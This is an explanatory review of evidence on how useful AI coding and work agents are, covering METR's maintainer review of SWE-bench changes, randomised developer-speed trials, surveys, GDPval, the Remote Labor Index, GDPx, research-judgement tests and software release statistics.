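In open-source software, volunteers called maintainers decide which changes go into a project. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they gave the main reason for any rejection.

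Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. The models scored 24 points lower on average under the maintainers' review than under the automatic grader. OpenAI's audits had found tests that rejected good code, and this review found that the tests also passed a lot of poor code.

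Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models lacked the ability to do better. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections for style.

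The review also contains evidence against simple overfitting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not measure. If Anthropic had trained only for the tests, it would have had little reason to improve code quality.

The gap between the two kinds of score seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. The review therefore gives strong evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the code was, but almost none about whether the gap was growing. The newest model in the review dates from September 2025.

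### Trials of developer speed

A randomised trial can measure directly whether AI helps people work faster. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and the developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) reports the latest and earlier results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
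|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed developers down in early 2025, when leading models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. A capable model can still slow an expert down if explaining the task and checking the result take longer than doing the work. Two later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect.

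METR considers the later trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer leaves 20 of the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, it will show a saving of only about 16%.

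An independent reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR believes that the true speed-up by early 2026 was larger than its trial estimated, but it cannot say by how much.

People report far larger gains when asked how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The same workers said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because someone may use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour that would have taken two days, but would never have spent two days on it. For a similar reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates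 of the human time that AI-written code replaces as an upper limit on the time saved.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Developers in the early 2025 trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

### Two tests of paid work

In autumn 2025, two new tests of professional work gave almost opposite impressions. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) suggested that the best model was close to matching experienced professionals, while the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, suggested that AI agents could do almost none of the work that freelancers sell online.

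| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Written by professionals in 44 occupations, based on their jobs | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
| Typical results | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, videos, 3D models and games |
| Human time | About 7 hours on average | About 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Question for the judges | Which is better, the AI's work or the professional's? | Would a reasonable client accept this as at least as good as the freelancer's work? |
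| Best result at launch | 47.6% wins or ties | 2.5% accepted |

Differences in the type of work explain much of the gap. In GDPval, models receive the files they need and mostly produce documents, which language models handle well. Many freelance projects require a model to use specialised design software and notice whether the result looks or sounds right. Low scores on these projects are evidence that models lack those abilities.

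Success rates also depend on a project's length and how it is scored. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent gets each part right 90% of the time. If the client needs all ten to be right, the agent succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If graders instead compare the agent's work with that of a professional who also makes mistakes, they might prefer the agent's about half the time. GDPval used this kind of comparison, so its result does not mean that a company could have used 47.6% of the model's work without changes.

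Current models are much stronger than those of 2025, but they can still score very low on newer tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a SemiAnalysis test of 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, says the tasks imitate real workplaces. A finance agent, for example, has to find what it needs among thousands of files. SemiAnalysis hopes the test will replace GDPval, which has models produce single documents.

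SemiAnalysis designed its test to be at the limit of current AI ability, so the 12% score does not measure how much professional work AI can do. Easier tasks from the same jobs would have produced a higher score. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, which came first, and GPT-6 Astra, which came third. Refusals reflect company policy and show very little about what a model can do. Astra would have come first if the three fields where the filters intervened had been excluded.

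Every model scored zero in law. That score alone doesn't show whether current models lack something that legal work needs or whether the tasks demand so many correct details at once that one mistake ruins the result.

### Research and judgement

Research questions test whether an agent can both decide what is worth doing and do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

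Here the agents could clearly write and run the code, so they failed because of poor judgement about the research. But two cases are too few to establish how often this happens. If such agents produced acceptable research half the time, two attempts would still both fail a quarter of the time. The judges had answered the same questions themselves, which made them well informed but perhaps less open to a different approach.

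METR has found a similar contrast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon work in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

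Models performed worse when they had to use judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

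This fits the idea that training with automatic rewards improves the skills that software can check and does less for the rest. But judgement is improving too. METR rated models' best evaluation designs as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because a skilled person must assess each answer.

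Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests testing AI with assessments that people already carry out. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions, and researchers could also see whether AI can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. These judges would know their field, and developers would find it hard to train AI for their decisions.

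### From more code to more software

Agents can already complete some very large real-world projects. In one case, they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covering 535,496 lines in 11 days. This is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than a team of programmers could write by hand. Anthropic, which sells Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so it has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

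A port rebuilds an existing program in another language or for another system. The original shows exactly what the new version should do, so a port is much easier to check than a new product. The project is strong evidence that agents don't always fail on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could have decided what Bun should do.

People who use agents also behave as if the agents are valuable. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. When researchers were asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. They work for the company that makes the agents and do not pay the bills, so their usage is weaker evidence than it would be at an ordinary firm.

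Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

The time spent on work other than coding could explain why releases increased less than code, without any weakness in the models. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work of a release, and planning, reviewing and agreeing on what to build make up the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The team can then make 30% more releases, which matches the increase the study found.

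The study cannot show that this is what happened. Unreliable models would also hold back releases if much of their code was poor and took extra time to fix. If the code is good and the organisations are slow, finished changes should wait a long time for approval and then pass with few corrections, whereas reviewers should send more changes back if the code is unreliable.

The downloads are harder to interpret as a measure of AI ability because they also depend on how much software people want. Even a perfect programmer could double the number of releases without changing that demand, and a good program may find no users because a similar one already exists.
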